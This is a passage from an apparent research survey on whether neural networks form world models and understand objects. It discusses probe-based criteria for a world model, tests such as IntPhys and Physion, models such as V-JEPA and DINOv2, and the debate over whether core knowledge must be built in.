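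A second view asks for less. *World Models* (2026), a survey, says that a world model need only represent whatever is sufficient for useful prediction and control. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn a modest version of this idea into conditions that researchers can check. A network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can turn its activations into a simplified description of the world, as a floor plan describes a room. To rule out trivial cases, they add three conditions:

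- **Learned:** an equally simple function of the input can't produce the same description.
- **Emergent:** the description isn't already contained in the output the task demands.
- **Causal:** the description determines some aspect of the output, so that changing it has a predictable effect.

These conditions separate findings that otherwise look alike. A count inside a model that has been asked "how many?" is not emergent, because the question requires it. The position labels that vision-language models use to match colours to shapes are causal, but they may not be learned in this sense, because every image patch comes with a position tag. The Othello model's representation of the board has the best claim to meeting all three conditions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also allow for "local" world models that work only for some inputs, and suspect that these are the most researchers can hope to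 find in general-purpose systems.

The third view is that "world model" means nothing more than good prediction. Few researchers defend this outright, but it follows from some purely behavioural definitions. Vafa and colleagues proved in 2024 that a model recovers the rules of a finite world if and only if it allows exactly the valid next steps after every valid sequence. On that definition, having a world model and predicting perfectly are the same thing. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg object that a table of every possible game of tic-tac-toe would predict perfectly, but that it isn't helpful to say such a table has a model of the game.

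The Manhattan results suggest that asking about a network's world model helps predict whether it will fail. Two networks that predict ordinary routes almost perfectly, and equally well, can behave very differently after a detour. Overall, the evidence best fits partial, task-bound representations. Models have states that stand for parts of a scene and affect what they do, but these states often stop working when the task, the layout or the length changes.

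### What counts as understanding an object?

Theories of objects in psychology differ too, and a model can satisfy one while failing another. Rutar and colleagues compare three.

Gestalt psychologists asked how people group parts of an image, for example by closeness or similarity. The same-object signal in DINOv2 is partial evidence of such grouping. Developmental psychologists also define objects by how they behave, for example by moving as a connected whole and affecting other things only on contact. Tests like IntPhys check whether a model expects objects to behave this way, though V-JEPA is weakest on contact between objects.

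Enactive theories hold that perceiving an object means perceiving what one can do with it. Rutar and colleagues give the example of a cup, which a person can drink from, but which a spider can hide in when it is empty and drown in when it is full. Peters and Kriegeskorte quote a similarly practical definition, in which an object is whatever comes along when someone grabs part of it and pulls.

Almost none of the tests in the earlier sections let a model act on anything, so by this standard they barely test object understanding. Rutar and colleagues point to an exception. Three 2024 language models controlled an agent in a simulated 3D world on 40 tasks modelled on animal experiments. They completed some simple tasks but did much worse on harder ones, and were not competitive with children aged 6 to 10. Those models are several generations old, so the design of the test is more informative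 than their scores.

However, not every ability seems to require action. A person can count birds on a distant wire without being able to act on them. The requirement is more plausible for solidity and collisions, where pushing things provides information that watching may not.

### Does knowledge of objects have to be built in?

Many developmental psychologists think that people are born with, or develop very early, specialised systems for objects, number and space, known as core knowledge. Some computer scientists have concluded that machines need them too. Garrido and colleagues argue that they don't, because V-JEPA acquired expectations about objects from ordinary video through a general learning method. The result didn't depend on a carefully chosen training task, since hiding random pixels instead of large blocks lowered accuracy on IntPhys by only about five points. A fairly small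 version of the model still scored above 85 per cent.

Garrido and colleagues suggest that V-JEPA may be weak on solidity and collisions because objects seldom interact in its training videos. They also accept that a system may have to handle objects to learn about such interactions. So the result may show that some core knowledge, but not all of it, can be learned from video.

Another reply is that the argument doesn't apply to infants, who expect hidden objects to persist after seeing far less than V-JEPA did and so may still need something built in. V-JEPA also has some structure built in, because its designers chose to give it position tags and to have it predict features instead of pixels.

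Other researchers have built objects into the architecture, which mainly improves generalisation. MONet (2019) learned without labels to divide computer-drawn scenes into objects. It was tested on scenes of one to three objects and still worked with six. The Neural Physics Engine predicts an object's motion by calculating the effect of each nearby object separately and adding up the effects. Because it uses the same calculation for every pair, it needs no new parts when a ball is added to the scene, and it remained stable with up to eight balls.

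Models that predict how objects behave often need the objects to be identified for them first. The Neural Physics Engine starts from a scene already divided into objects. On Physion, a test of physical prediction, the best systems came close to human performance on some tasks, but they had direct access to the simulator's record of the scene. Systems that worked from images did worse. Rutar and colleagues criticize this approach for doing the "hard (cognitive) work" for the system. MONet divides the scene into objects itself, but it doesn't predict how they will behave.

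It is also unclear whether a machine needs the mechanisms people use. Peters and Kriegeskorte expected object vision to depend on recurrent processing, in which a network's later results feed back into its earlier stages. But *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) found that feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks that others had thought required it. DINOv2 also groups the parts of an object over short distances without feedback or built-in representations of objects, which suggests that designers may not need to build in the first stage of object vision. There is stronger evidence for building in a way to remember objects that move out of sight, since larger versions of V-JEPA 2 did not reliably do better at this.
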